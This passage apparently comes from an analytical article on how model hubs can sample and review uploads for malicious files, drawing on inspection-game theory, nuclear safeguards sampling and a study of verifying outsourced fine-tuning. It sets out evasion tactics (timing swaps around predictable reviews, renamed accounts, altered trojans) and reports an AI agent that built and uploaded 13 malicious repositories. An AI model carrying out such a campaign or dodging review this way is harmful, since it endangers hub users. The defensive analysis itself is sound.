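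Review deters an upload altogether only if r × Se exceeds G/(G + L). If the uploader's loss from detection were equivalent to 1,000 downloads, reviewers would need a detection risk of 23% for pickle models and 9% for the others, or about 740 reviews a day. If the loss were equivalent to only 100 downloads, they would need a risk of 50% for the non-pickle models, but reviewing every one of them would achieve only 40%. Mir2k was a new account, and someone who can open another in minutes has little to lose, so limiting the damage seems more realistic on a hub than deterrence.

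If uploaders publish only files that pass a public scanner, the scanner adds nothing to their risk of detection, so a hub also needs human review or a private test. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) models one inspector facing a large number of people who influence each other. Uploaders on a hub could similarly learn from each other's removals without testing the reviewers themselves.

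### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, study how customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model can check that it did the work properly. The company commits to a record of every stage before the customer chooses which parts to recompute. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 parts, checking 10 at random has about a 65% chance of detecting it. A company that can watch the checks while it is still working may move its tampering to parts that seem less likely to be checked. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing the parts to check after all the records are fixed, or changing the selection method often.

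On a hub, reviewers can save a list of current commits and checksums, draw a random sample from it, and inspect the versions listed. If they drew the names first and downloaded the files a day later, an uploader who learned of the selection could replace a malicious file before the download.

The timing of reviews matters too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game in which an inspector has a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods, and a potential violator can count the visits. Suppose there is one visit in two days, and the violator gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for no violation. The inspector visits on the first day with probability p. Violating that day is worth 1 − 2p on average. Waiting is worth p, because the violator can safely violate on the second day if the visit has already happened, and otherwise refrain. The inspector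 does best by setting p = 1/3, which makes the two options equal and leaves the violator an expected gain of 1/3.

If the violator can't see whether the visit has happened, the inspector can reduce the expected gain to zero by choosing either day with equal probability. A hub's reviewers can inspect copies without notifying the uploader, but they would lose this advantage by announcing that the month's review is over. According to *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector who can commit to the right random plan can keep the other side from breaking the rules, but only while inspections remain.

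### Sampling by nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors design their samples for a thief who chooses how to hide the theft. Suppose a store has 500 containers, and a thief needs the contents of ten. The thief could empty ten containers, which is easy to detect in any one of them, or take a fifth from each of 50, which affects more containers but is harder to measure. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected container, inspectors need to sample about 130 containers in the first case and 30 in the second. They could cover both by quickly checking 130 containers and measuring 30 of them precisely.

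Reviewers could likewise combine many quick checks with a few deep ones. However, a thief has to open a minimum number of containers because each has limited capacity, while a single repository can reach any number of downloads, so an attacker who can make one malicious model popular needs no others. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that tampering is harder to detect when the attacker concentrates it in as few parts as possible. This is another reason to review the most exposed models in full.

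In slides for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference, Krieger counts safeguards as effective if legal behaviour is a state's best strategy. In the games Krieger compares, an inspection that comes too late is as bad for the inspector as one that misses the violation. The same is broadly true on a hub, because removing a malicious model doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded. But unlike a state caught breaking a treaty, an uploader caught on a hub can return the next day under a new name.

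### Linked repositories

Uploaders who spread an attack over many repositories take a greater risk of detection. If reviewers open each of 13 uploads with probability 10% and recognise a hazard 80% of the time, each has an 8% chance of being found. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.8)^13 = 66%.

On average, the reviews alone would find only one of the 13. If finding one always led to the others, the expected number found would rise to 8.6.

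The 66% figure applies if reviewers recognise each upload independently. If all 13 use the same trick, and there is an 80% chance that reviewers understand it and a 20% chance that it always fools them, the chance of finding at least one is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^13), or 60%.

A campaign on 24 November used 13 repositories. ThreatRoundup, summarising research by JFrog, reports that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested them. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the malicious program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's access keys to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

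The 66% chance is too high for this campaign, because only two of the repositories were fake models. Nine were malformed files for testing how software loads a tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, and two were for storing stolen data. A reviewer might have thought those 11 odd without recognising an attack. If only the fake models were recognisable, the chance of finding at least one was about 15%. That figure also assumes the reviewer opened them before they were removed, which happened within hours of the upload.

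Finding one fake model would have exposed the rest if reviewers had followed the account's permanent ID. The account changed its name between the two fake models, so a search for the old name could have missed the second. Separate accounts are harder to connect, but shared code can link them, as HiddenLayer found with the fake OpenAI model from May. KIberblick identified a copy on Ollama by its checksum. But checksums wouldn't have connected Mir2k's two models, because one contained the trojan in plain form and the other a compressed version. If an uploader uses new accounts and different code for every repository, finding one may not help reviewers find the others.

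### Periodic samples and continuous review

A reviewing body can draw a random sample from the whole hub once a month, or review new and changed files every day. The two give different information:

| Question | Monthly random sample | Continuous review of new and changed files |
|---|---|---|
| How many hazards could be online on a given date? | An upper limit for that date | No answer without an earlier sample and removal records |
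| How many hazards arrive? | No direct answer | An estimate or upper limit |
| How quickly do reviewers detect them? | Little evidence | The delay for each hazard found |
| Are there hazards in old, unchanged files? | Some evidence | None, unless an improved test reopens old reviews |

A hazard that stays online for three days has only a 10% chance of being on a monthly list, and reviewers then check only a sample of that list. If the listing date is predictable, an uploader could also restore a clean template the day before and put the hazardous one back afterwards. Random dates make this harder, and reviewers can check a repository's earlier versions if its history is still available.

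Continuous review can use a random sample of uploads. Reviewing 5% of new repositories, or 150 a day, takes 25 hours of work daily. If reviewers found no hazards in 30 days, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 60 of the month's 90,000 uploads were hazardous. The sample must include repositories that later disappear, so reviewers need to copy the selected files as soon as they are uploaded.

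A sample from a fixed list and continuous review can also be combined. Suppose a sample of 10,000 from the November list and a month of continuous review both find no hazards. With each limit set at 97.5% confidence, at most about 1,280 hazards could remain among the reviewed versions on the original list and the month's new uploads, assuming that reviewers recognise every hazard they open. Old repositories with new commits need a third sample, drawn from the hub's log of changes. Without it, a model like Mir2k's could pass review on 25 November, become dangerous the next day and be left out of the count.
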